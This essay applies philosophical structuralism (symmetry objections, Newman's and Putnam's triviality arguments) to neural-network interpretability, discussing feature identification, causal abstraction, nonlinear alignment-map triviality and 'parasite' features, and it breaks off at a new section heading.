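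The complex numbers include a number $i$ whose square is −1. The square of $-i$ is also −1. If we swap $i$ and $-i$ everywhere, every true equation stays true. For example,

$$(2+i)(3+i) = 5+5i \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad (2-i)(3-i) = 5-5i$$

A swap like this is a symmetry, or automorphism, which is a relabelling that leaves all the relations in the structure unchanged. Ketland (2006), in *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles*, calls two items structurally indiscernible if some symmetry takes one to the other. The only symmetry of the natural numbers in their order leaves every number in place, so the difficulty does not arise in Benacerraf's own example.

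Burgess and Jukka Keränen turned such symmetries into an objection. If there is nothing more to a position than its relations within the structure, then two positions with the same structural properties must be one position. The numbers $i$ and $-i$ have the same structural properties, so $i$ would equal $-i$ and $2i$ would be 0, which is false. Button (2006), in *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, adds that by the same reasoning the Euclidean plane would have only one point, because we can slide the plane to move any point onto any other without changing any distances.

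The name "$i$" can't distinguish the two square roots of $-1$, since nothing in the structure ties it to one root rather than the other. The objection is to Shapiro's kind of structuralism, which treats positions as objects. Hellman avoids it because his version has no positions that could turn out to be identical, but he can't single out $i$ from within the structure either.

### A circle of seven days

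Language models contain structures with similar symmetries. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Mistral 7B represents the days of the week in clusters at the corners of a heptagon. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation vector towards the next day, which suggested that the places between the corners might also have meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested how models use the gaps between days, found little evidence for this, and concluded that the days are better described as seven separate spokes. Seven separate features are also a simpler case for structuralism, because we can count their possible relabellings.

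Suppose that the heptagon is perfectly regular and that somebody has removed the labels. We know all the distances between the seven features and want to put the labels back. We can give "Monday" to any of the seven. "Tuesday" then has to go to one of Monday's two neighbours, and after that the distances determine the rest. There are therefore

$$7 \times 2 = 14$$

ways to attach the labels, and all of them fit the distances perfectly. Seven are rotations of the correct labelling, including the correct one itself, and the other seven are mirror images.

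If we learn which two features are the weekend, but not which of them is Saturday, only the correct labelling and one mirror image remain. The mirror image swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday, and leaves Wednesday where it is. To exclude it, we need an irregularity that treats the two sides differently, such as Friday lying closer to the weekend than Monday does. Learning that Wednesday lies further out than the rest would not help, because the mirror image preserves that too.

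| What we know about the seven features | Labellings left | Days we still can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there are seven | 5,040 | All seven |
| Distances around a regular circle | 14 | All seven |
| Distances, and which way time runs | 7 | All seven |
| Distances, and which pair is the weekend | 2 | Saturday and Sunday, Friday and Monday, Thursday and Tuesday |
| Distances, the weekend pair, and a difference between its two sides | 1 | None |

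The relations among the features for the days of the week could mark out a pair, for instance if two neighbours were closer together than any other two. But those relations don't determine whether the pair stands for the weekend or for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a strict structuralist has to be careful about calling it the weekend.

The example also shows that features differ from numbers in how they relate to the world. Burgess points out that a structuralist can explain how numbers apply to the world, because their relations to things outside the series follow from their places in it. Counting uses only the order of the series, so the place of 7 is enough to make it the number of the dwarfs. But the Monday feature's place on a regular circle doesn't make it respond to texts about Mondays, since the other six features have places exactly like it. A structuralist about features therefore needs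 the texts to distinguish Monday from Thursday, but if she includes them, a feature's identity no longer depends only on its position among other features.

Heptagons in real models are not perfectly regular. Measured to enough decimal places, the distances between features would almost certainly all differ, so only one labelling would preserve them exactly. Every feature would then have a unique place in its own network. But this is much less useful for finding the same feature in another network. If one training run pushes Tuesday outwards and another pushes Saturday outwards, matching the irregularities would pair Tuesday with Saturday. An irregularity can help match features across networks only if training produces it consistently.

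### Knowing how many without knowing which

The philosopher James Ladyman answered the objection about $i$ and $-i$ by changing the rule for when two positions are the same. The old rule compared their properties one position at a time. The new one, in Button's formulation, compares their relations to everything in the structure:

$$x = y \iff \text{for every relation } Y \text{ and every } z:\ Y(x,z) \leftrightarrow Y(y,z)$$

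Let $Y$ be the relation of adding up to zero, and let $z$ be $-i$. The number $i$ has this relation to $-i$, but $-i$ doesn't have it to itself, so the two are different. Philosophers call such items weakly discernible. The weekday features are also weakly discernible, as are the points of the plane, because each point is a nonzero distance from every other point and zero distance from itself.

Ketland finds the reply trivial because the relation that is supposed to explain identity presupposes it. To say that two numbers add up to zero, we write $x + y = 0$, which contains the equals sign. One could raise the same objection to distance, since two points are zero distance apart only if they are the same point.

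Even the new rule fails for some structures. In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots (nodes) that may be joined by lines (edges), and the simplest structure that fails is a graph with two nodes and no edges. Neither node has any relation to the other that it doesn't also have to itself, so under the rule the two would be a single node.

In *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology*, Leitgeb and Ladyman (2007) accept that two objects can be distinct even when no relation tells them apart, and they conclude that identity needs no explanation. Graph theorists count two unlabelled graphs with exactly two nodes, one with an edge and one without. The two nodes in the graph without an edge are distinct, though no relation in the graph tells them apart. Larger graphs can have such nodes too. Of the 156 unlabelled graphs with six nodes, 11 have at least two nodes that no edge touches. Leitgeb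 and Ladyman therefore treat the fact that two nodes are distinct as part of the graph, just as the successor relation is part of the structure of the natural numbers.

Button objects that if nothing distinguishes two things, we could never know whether there are two of them or only one. Leitgeb and Ladyman answer that we know there are two nodes because we start with a graph in which an edge joins them, and erasing the edge leaves both. Button proposes a compromise that treats positions as objects in most structures but follows Hellman's approach for the few with indistinguishable positions. Normand (2018), in *Criteria of identity and the hermeneutic goal of ante rem structuralism*, criticises the appeal to mathematical practice because the challenge was to a philosophical claim about what mathematical objects are.

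Neural networks can have indistinguishable parts too. Suppose an engineer copies a neuron, with all its incoming weights, and halves the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. The network computes exactly what it did before. The two neurons always have the same activation, and each is related to the other just as it is related to itself. Leitgeb and Ladyman's approach gives two neurons, which is correct. Ladyman's earlier rule gives one, which seems to be the right number of features, since most researchers would say that the network now stores one feature twice. So a rule that is too coarse for graphs may suit features well. The rule also keeps the seven weekday features separate, as it should, because they are at a distance from each other.

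For features, though, the main difficulty is identifying each one, not counting them. With either reply, we can establish that there are seven weekday features, but not which one is Monday. In *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, Shapiro thinks mathematics doesn't need to answer this kind of question, since mathematicians can say "let $i$ be one of them".

Räz (2015) argues in *Say My Name* that mathematicians often need more than this. For example, given four places with no relations between them, mathematicians count six operations that swap two places and leave the other two alone, one for each pair. To tell these operations apart, they number the places from 1 to 4, so that swapping 1 with 2 differs from swapping 1 with 3. But those numbers are not part of the structure. Using the structure alone, they could describe only one situation, in which some two places swap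 and the others don't. Similarly, the weekday circle lets us say that some feature lies between two others, but the name "Monday" has to come from outside the circle.

Engineers face a version of this problem with the parts of ordinary computers, as Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, explain. Consider a gate with two inputs, which outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and otherwise outputs 0 volts:

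| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 5 V means "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The gate computes "and" on the first reading and "or" on the second. The gate's own behaviour favours neither reading. Some philosophers conclude that only the meaning of the signals can settle which function the gate computes. Others reply that there is no fact about this. Doherty and Dewhurst defend structuralism about computation but accept that the gate's structure is compatible with both readings.

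### Ten shuffled digits

The symmetry objection shows that position might fail to identify a feature. Whether it does in practice depends on how irregular real networks are and whether the same irregularities recur across training runs. Lässig (2025) tested this in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, using small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each was connected to a layer of 50 hidden neurons by 50 weights. Lässig calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of output neurons, which gave a ten-by-ten table. Lässig then shuffled the neurons so their order gave no clue, and tried to work out from the table alone which neuron represented which digit.

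The most successful method used a reference table, which Lässig made by averaging the tables of five networks in which the digit each neuron represented was known. For each test network, a program tried all 3,628,800 orders of the ten neurons and chose the one whose table came closest to the reference. As an invented example with three digits, suppose the reference similarities are 0.6 between 3 and 8, 0.3 between 1 and 8, and 0.1 between 1 and 3. In a new network, neurons X and Z have a similarity of 0.6, Y and Z have 0.3, and X and Y have 0.1. The only assignment that fits exactly is X as 3, Y as 1 and Z as 8.

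Lässig also trained a second network, a decoder, to predict a neuron's digit from the table.

| Digit networks | Correct by matching | Correct by trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Trained without dropout | 38% | 25% |
| Untrained | 12% | 10% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% |

Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, here a fifth of the hidden ones, so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them. In the networks trained with dropout, the correct order fitted the reference far better than any other order, whereas without dropout many wrong orders fitted almost as well. Lässig suggests that dropout forces similar digits to share hidden neurons, which would make the pattern of similarities more distinctive.

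Lässig then repeated the matching with fewer neurons. With only two, the result had to be exactly at chance, and it was. Two neurons have a single similarity between them, which is the same in both directions, so, like $i$ and $-i$, they can't be told apart by their relation to each other. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added neurons, up to the full ten.

In a further test, the decoder received the target neuron's similarities to the other nine but not the similarities among those nine, and its accuracy fell substantially. Similarly, it is hard to identify a town from its distances to nine unnamed towns, but if you also know how far those nine are from each other, you can compare the whole pattern with a map. So if position identifies these neurons at all, it is mostly position in the whole pattern, and a neuron's own similarities are a poor substitute.

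The 100% result is impressive, though it comes from only ten test networks and an easy task. The reference also worked well when the test networks had different numbers and sizes of hidden layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on one design. But the 38% result may matter more for the question of identity. The networks trained without dropout recognised digits about as well as the others, so their neuron for 3 was just as much a neuron for 3, but it usually couldn't be identified by its position. It seems, then, that a neuron can stand for 3 without having the position that neurons for 3 have in other networks. A structuralist could answer that a better measure of similarity might reveal a shared pattern that cosines miss. Cosines are a questionable measure, because in some designs they depend on how the hidden neurons are scaled.

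Lässig also shuffled the 784 input neurons, one for each pixel, and trained a decoder to predict each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. The decoder explained 84% of the variation for networks trained without dropout and 70% for networks trained with it. Lässig doesn't know why the networks without dropout did better this time. The choice of target made the task easier in one respect, because a pixel's distance from the centre stays the same if we rotate or reflect the image. The decoder therefore never had to tell left from right or top from bottom, which a symmetry would have made difficult.

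### Reading a mouse's neurons from their correlations

Many neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. These preferred angles form a circle, because an edge turned by 180 degrees looks the same. They therefore raise the same problem as the days of the week. Lässig (2026) studied this problem in recordings from real brains in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*.

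The main data set covered 12,894 neurons from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's cortex, recorded while the mouse watched film clips. Lässig calculated how strongly the responses of each pair of neurons were correlated and then discarded the clips. A decoder predicted each neuron's preferred orientation from only the correlations among 512 neurons at a time. Lässig trained it using the known orientations of half of the neurons and tested it on the other half.

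The average error was about 25 degrees, compared with 45 for a decoder with no information and 41 for one that always gave the best single answer. Less noisy correlations, taken from a computer model fitted to the same recordings, reduced the error to 20 degrees.

These averages combine very different errors for different orientations. In the real recordings, the error was 19 degrees for neurons that preferred near-horizontal or near-vertical orientations and 36 to 39 degrees for neurons that preferred diagonals, so the decoder could hardly tell one diagonal from the other. When the decoder only had to classify a neuron's preference as closer to horizontal or to vertical, it was right for 79% of the neurons, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

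To find out where the information came from, Lässig sorted the neurons into eight groups by preferred orientation and averaged the correlations within and between groups. The result was nearly a perfect circular pattern, in which the correlation between two groups depended mostly on the angle between them. A perfect pattern of this kind would leave

$$8 \times 2 = 16$$

labellings that fit equally well, for the same reason that the regular heptagon leaves 14. Lässig confirmed this by comparing one half of the neurons with the other under all 40,320 possible labellings. With the real correlations, the correct labelling fitted best. When Lässig replaced them with the nearest perfectly circular pattern, the comparison always found one of the 16, but it was no better than chance at finding the right one.

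The decoder could therefore identify the vertical group only from a departure from the circular pattern. In the primary visual area, V1, the responses of neurons in the group centred on 90 degrees were unusually similar to each other, with an average correlation 1.77 times that within the other groups. The difference remained when Lässig took equal numbers of neurons from every group, so the group's size did not explain it.

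Lässig checked the explanation on artificial neurons. When these had a perfectly circular pattern, a decoder learned their order around the circle but not which orientation was which. When Lässig made the neurons near one orientation more similar to each other, the decoder found the correct orientations in all 15 runs. Such an irregularity is therefore enough to identify the orientations, but this doesn't prove that the mouse decoder relied on it, because Lässig found no way to remove the irregularity from the real data without revealing the correct orientations.

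### Does position need a key?

Both studies needed labels. The reference table for digits came from networks whose output neurons Lässig had already identified, and the mouse decoder learned from neurons with known orientations. The studies therefore leave open whether position alone fixes what a neuron stands for, or does so only for someone who has such labels.

Lässig considers a similar objection in the study of digits, that the decoder supplies the meaning from outside. A computer can read the same string of bits as a picture or as music, depending on the program, and the choice of program is a convention. Lässig replies that the matching finds a pattern already in the networks, which recurs across different designs, so it is not a convention of this kind.

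This reply is right about the pattern, but we still need a key. If we swap the labels "3" and "8" in the reference table, the program will pair exactly the same neurons, with the same goodness of fit, but will now label every neuron for 3 an "8". The similarities therefore establish which neuron in one network corresponds to which in another, but not that both stand for 3.

But a key can be very small. On the regular circle of weekdays, labelling one feature "Monday" reduces the 14 possibilities to two, and labelling a second one "Tuesday" leaves only one, because the relations among the features then determine the other five labels. Lässig found something similar in the mouse data by training a decoder on orientations shifted by a different random rotation in each sample. The labels then contained information about how the neurons' preferred orientations differed, but not about which of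 them was vertical. After a single correction that rotated or reflected all its answers together, this decoder was as accurate as the original.

The same irregularity can also correspond to different orientations in different brain areas. In V1, the neurons most similar to each other preferred orientations around 90 degrees. In RL, a neighbouring area, the most similar neurons preferred orientations around 112 degrees, although the animal had watched the same clips, so a rule learned in V1 would give the wrong orientation in RL. Lässig trained three decoders on V1 and tested them on a third area, AL. One had an error of 58 degrees, which fell to 32 after one correction was applied to all its answers. That decoder had recovered some of the arrangement but assigned the wrong orientations to it.

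Results from other animals were weaker still. Lässig used recordings from 33 mice that had all watched the same moving stripes, and tested decoders on mice not used to train them. When each sample of neurons came from one mouse, the average error was 43 degrees, not clearly better than the best single guess. When each sample mixed neurons from several mice, the error fell to about 35 to 38 degrees. Lässig attributes the failure with single mice to the small number of neurons recorded in each. This may be correct, but the success with mixed samples is not evidence that a neuron's position within its own brain fixes what it responds to, because neurons in different mice are not connected. Lässig could correlate them only because all the mice had seen the same stripes, so those correlations already depend on the input.

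Even within one mouse, the correlations depended partly on what the animal had watched. When Lässig used some film clips for training and others for testing, the error in the real recordings rose from 25 to 34 degrees.

The digit networks provide a simple argument that position alone doesn't fix content. Their first layer connects every pixel to every hidden neuron, so training doesn't depend on which pixels are adjacent. Suppose we scramble the 784 pixels in the same way in every image and train new networks on the results. Because the starting weights are random, training will produce the same range of output tables as before, and Lässig's method will work just as well, labelling one neuron "3". But this network wouldn't recognise an ordinary picture of a 3, and the neuron responds to a scatter of dots that no person would see as a digit.

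A structuralist could reply that the two neurons do have the same content, because each represents whichever class has a certain place among the ten. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the neurons with very little content, since neither would represent anything about what a 3 looks like.

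## How much structure alone can settle

A structuralist who says that a neuron represents whichever class has a certain place among the ten must explain what counts as a place. Lässig chose cosine similarity in advance as the relation between neurons that defines it. If the structuralist claims only that *some* relation arranges the neurons in a certain pattern, the claim is almost empty, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928.

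### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among physical events, and not what the events or relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided that it contains the right number of things.

Take four features, a, b, c and d, and suppose somebody claims that they form a line, meaning that some relation puts one of them first, another second, and so on. In mathematics a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. We can therefore make a suitable relation by picking an order, such as c, a, d, b, and listing which feature comes before which:

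$$(c,a),\ (c,d),\ (c,b),\ (a,d),\ (a,b),\ (d,b)$$

Four features can be put in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and each order gives a relation of the required kind. A claim that the features form a square would allow only 24 ÷ 8 = 3 different arrangements, because a square has eight symmetries, but one arrangement is enough to make the claim true. Either claim would be true of any four objects, so we learn from it only that there are four features.

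We can avoid the problem by naming the relation. The claim that each feature activates the next one and no other might well be false, and at most one of the 24 orders could make it true. But activation is not part of the pattern, because the pattern would be the same if each feature suppressed the next. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, saying he had never really meant that we know only structure.

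### Computation in a rock

Hilary Putnam argued similarly against the idea that a physical system computes whenever its states match the states of a program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves among a fixed number of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock also changes constantly, as it warms up or loses a few atoms, and we can call its next four states r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define "A" as "r1 or r3" and "B" as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B too. Similarly, John Searle suggested in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

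The usual reply is that the rock matches what the automaton did but not what it would have done from a different starting state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a stricter requirement from the philosopher David Chalmers. The physical system must divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and the causal relations among the parts must match. Researchers can test this kind of requirement on neural networks because they can change any part of a network and run it again.

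### Swapping one value at a time

These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which says that an algorithm describes a network correctly if changes to the algorithm's variables have the same effects as corresponding changes inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the theory with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

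A network might get the right answers in some other way. Researchers test for this with interchange interventions, which replace one value inside the network with the value it would have had for another input.

1. Run the network on a *base* input, such as triangle–triangle and triangle–square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a *source* input, such as square–triangle and triangle–triangle, and record the activations of the part that supposedly stores whether the first pair matches. Here it doesn't.
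3. Run the base input again, but overwrite that part with the recorded activations.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's. With the same replacement, the algorithm has two pairs that don't match, so its answer changes to "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons store the result for the first pair and four others store the result for the second. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two results. The network agreed with the algorithm on all of them, and also whenever both results came from other inputs.

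Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons, so researchers first translate the network's state with an alignment map. Suppose that two neurons have the values (3,1) for the base and (2,4) for the source, and that the variable we want is the difference between them. The map turns each pair into a sum and a difference, which gives (4,2) and (6,−2). We keep the base's sum, take the source's difference, and get (4,−2). Running the map backwards gives (1,3), which we put into the network. In general, if $\phi$ is the alignment map,

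$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{one part of } \phi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{the rest of } \phi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

A method called distributed alignment search adjusts the map until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. For a network trained on the two pairs, rotating the hidden state was enough to reveal the obvious algorithm, although no set of individual neurons matched it.

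### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under five conditions, there is always such a map that makes the algorithm agree with the network on every interchange intervention.

- **Countable inputs.** We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with texts or digital images.
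- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- **Reachable answers.** At every layer, each possible answer has some state that would make the network give it.
- **Enough room.** The network has a coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order of layers, and at least one spare coordinate per layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network already solves the task.

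Most of these conditions are easy to meet. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information, if we ignore rounding.

A simplified example shows why the theorem holds. We number all the inputs and give the layer two coordinates. The map turns the state for input 17 into (17,17), the state for input 52 into (52,52), and so on. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can treat the first as storing whether the first pair matches. To swap this result from input 52 into input 17, we replace the first coordinate of (17,17) with 52 and get (52,17).

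No input produces (52,17), so we can choose which state the map turns it back into. We work out what the algorithm would answer with the first pair from input 52 and the second pair from input 17, then choose an unused state that makes the network give that answer. We never run out of states, because there are uncountably many for each answer and only countably many combinations of inputs. The full proof builds a map like this for each layer in turn.

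The algorithm's answer comes from the map, and the network only has to output it. The map is like Putnam's definition of "A" as "r1 or r3", but it also covers what would happen under interventions. Requiring this was supposed to rule out definitions like Putnam's, so Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than his.

Newman argued that structure alone settles only how many things there are. The theorem lets us conclude slightly more about a network, namely that it is large enough, keeps its inputs distinct, can give every answer and solves the task. These facts don't tell us which algorithm the network uses when several solve the task and fit in the same space. They also can't show that the network has a feature for "the first pair matches", because an algorithm without that variable would pass the same test.

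### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training alignment maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next allowed rotations and reflections, and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

The first experiment used a small network trained on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the scores for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as though its variables were no longer there. With nonlinear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

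The other experiment used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But nonlinear maps scored 100% on the untrained versions of all the models, including the two smaller ones that never learned the task.

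These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model can score perfectly on the swaps because every swapped state passes through the map. If we swap nothing, running the map forwards and then backwards returns the original state, so the model still fails at the task.

The maps did have limits. Every kind of map stayed at about 50% on one algorithm for the two pairs, which copies the first object and computes the rest in one step. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning the maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but the maps were hard to learn for only one of the three algorithms in that experiment. A more telling failure is that scores were low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data.

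### Forty-five thousand explanations

The theorem depends on very complicated maps, but several explanations can fit a network even without them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit from the inputs to the output.

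Several algorithms compute this function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only A is 1 or only B is.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match these two algorithms to groups of neurons in the same network, all with perfect interchange scores, and both algorithms had perfect matches. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with circuits and then looking for interpretations of their neurons. They found 85 circuits that did the whole task alone, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the same paper gives only 25, which is still far from one.)

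This is close to the dispute between Ernie and Johnny. Whether the network has a feature for "not both" depends on which algorithm we match to it, and both algorithms meet the same conditions. But the counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two explanations count as different even if they place the same algorithm in slightly different neurons. The task is also unusually simple. It has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so we have only about four values to interpret for each neuron.

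Training networks to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked equally well. Nobody can run such a complete search on a large language model, so it is unclear how many explanations one would have.

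### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary language model that correctly continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". An engineer adds a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but gives it no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

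We can put invented numbers on this. Let the first coordinate be the new neuron, at −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let the second be the direction that controls the verb, which is singular if the coordinate is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their states are

$$\text{man: } (-1,\,-0.5) \qquad\qquad \text{woman: } (1,\,-0.5)$$

The map from the earlier example turns the two coordinates into a sum and a difference. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". If we put the sum for "woman" into the state for "man" and keep the difference of −0.5, we get (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The neuron for gender plays no part in what the model does with ordinary sentences, but this result makes it look as though the model has a feature that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

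Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that invertible linear maps can find one whenever two such directions exist and the inputs form sufficiently tight, well-separated groups along the first. Rotations can too, under stricter conditions.

They then looked for parasites in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Pythia-1B, they found a strong link from the gender of the subject to the number of the verb, although no competent speaker of English follows such a rule. Their second case is more worrying because the feature was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a variable that seemed to represent this carry. Replacing its value with its value from 18 + 11,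 where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps like this usually had the predicted effect.

But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. When the researchers removed the plane containing both directions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The plane could control the answer, but the model added almost as well without it. This is strong evidence of a parasite but not proof, because models sometimes compensate for missing parts. Llama may still represent the carried digit somewhere else.

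### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply to the theorem is to forbid complicated maps. The map in the proof stores a separate answer for every combination of inputs, which a linear map can't do. A linear map's scores also seem to depend more on what the network has learned. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the most complex map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, while the linear map improved along with the model and came close to perfect only at the end.

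There is also reason to expect linear maps to find variables that a network uses, because the next layer reads a state through weighted sums and can easily use information that a linear map can extract. But some variables aren't linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that store each symbol's position in the size of a vector rather than its direction, where a linear method would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between unrestricted and restricted maps a dilemma, because unrestricted maps make the test trivial, while restricted ones assume an answer to part of the question the test was meant to settle.

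The restriction doesn't guarantee a unique or faithful explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found their rival algorithms without changing coordinates, and parasite features can arise even with linear maps.

Linearity goes beyond bare structure, since a pattern of causes and effects contains no straight lines. It isn't an artefact of the coordinates either, because a linear map stays linear under any change of basis. The way each layer reads the one before it justifies the restriction to linear maps. That is intrinsic to the network as a whole, but it gives no single direction an identity of its own, since the directions for French and Monday are equally straight.

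### Natural parts

Philosophers have often answered Newman by saying that only some relations count. David Lewis held that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Being an electron, for instance, would be more natural than being either an electron or a teaspoon. On this view, the claim that four features form a line is informative if it means that a *natural* relation orders them.

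The theorem shows that we need natural items as well as natural relations. Neural networks seem to offer good candidates for natural relations, because one neuron really does affect another through a weight. But the interventions in the theorem also have real effects on the network, even though the items that produce those effects are artifacts of the alignment map.

An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard helps explain what natural items might be. Two circuits solve the task with two pairs of objects. The first checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. The second has a component that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It also has a component that checks whether the first pair matches, but the circuit never uses that result. The final answer and the first pair's result together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible translation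 can turn the second circuit's variables into the first's.

If we allow any translation, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm, which seems wrong. Intervening on the circuits shows that "the first pair matches" is a working part of only the first. There, we can change whether the first pair counts as matching by setting one value. In the second circuit, setting that value doesn't change the answer unless we also replace the other component with one that ignores the first pair.

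This gives naturalness a fairly clear meaning without deep metaphysics. An item is natural if the network's own components use it, so that we can change it without rebuilding them. But this property is not intrinsic to the item, because the component that checks the first pair could be identical in both circuits and still be a working part in one and idle in the other.

If we prefer simple maps instead, we need a way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. A complex probe may learn the concept for itself instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers proposed several ways to limit or measure a probe's complexity but never settled on one. Simplicity also depends on which variables we start with. In the example with sums and differences,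 the difference is a combination of two neurons, but if we had started with the sum and the difference, each neuron would be a combination of those two. To say which description is simpler, we have to look again at what the network's components use.

### Asking what happens with new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two match, however contrived the map. We at least learn from the match how to control the network, and they think we could hardly ask for more if we cared only about a fixed set of inputs. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't tested, and even a perfect match may not help us predict that.

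Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can judge whether the pairs match, meaning that the items are the same in both pairs or different in both. The child can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child really checks each pair and compares the results, we should expect the same success when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state we took to represent sameness may represent only sameness of faces.

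The maps for the Pythia models did badly by this standard, since they failed on new names. Linear maps have sometimes done better. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

However, much depends on how new the inputs are. The nonlinear maps worked on new test sentences, as long as the names were familiar. Swaps of the parasite features also worked on inputs that the researchers had kept out of the map's training. We can reject the link between gender and verbs because it predicts that the model will write "the woman are", which the model doesn't do. The carried digit is harder to reject in this way, because an algorithm that carries digits predicts the right answers to new sums. The evidence against it is that the model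 could still add after the plane was removed.

If two explanations make the same predictions about everything we might test, there may be no reason to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrange's way or in Hamilton's. The two versions describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. A researcher who only wants to predict and control a network could likewise accept several explanations, but that would not settle whether the network has a feature for "not both".

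The appeal to new inputs separates useful matches from contrived ones better than the other replies do, but it also relies most on facts other than structure. To say that the child should succeed with arrows, we have to know that the new objects are arrows, that they point up or down, and which answers are correct. These are facts about inputs and outputs, and a copy of the internal state alone would not preserve them.

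## Relations to inputs, outputs and the world

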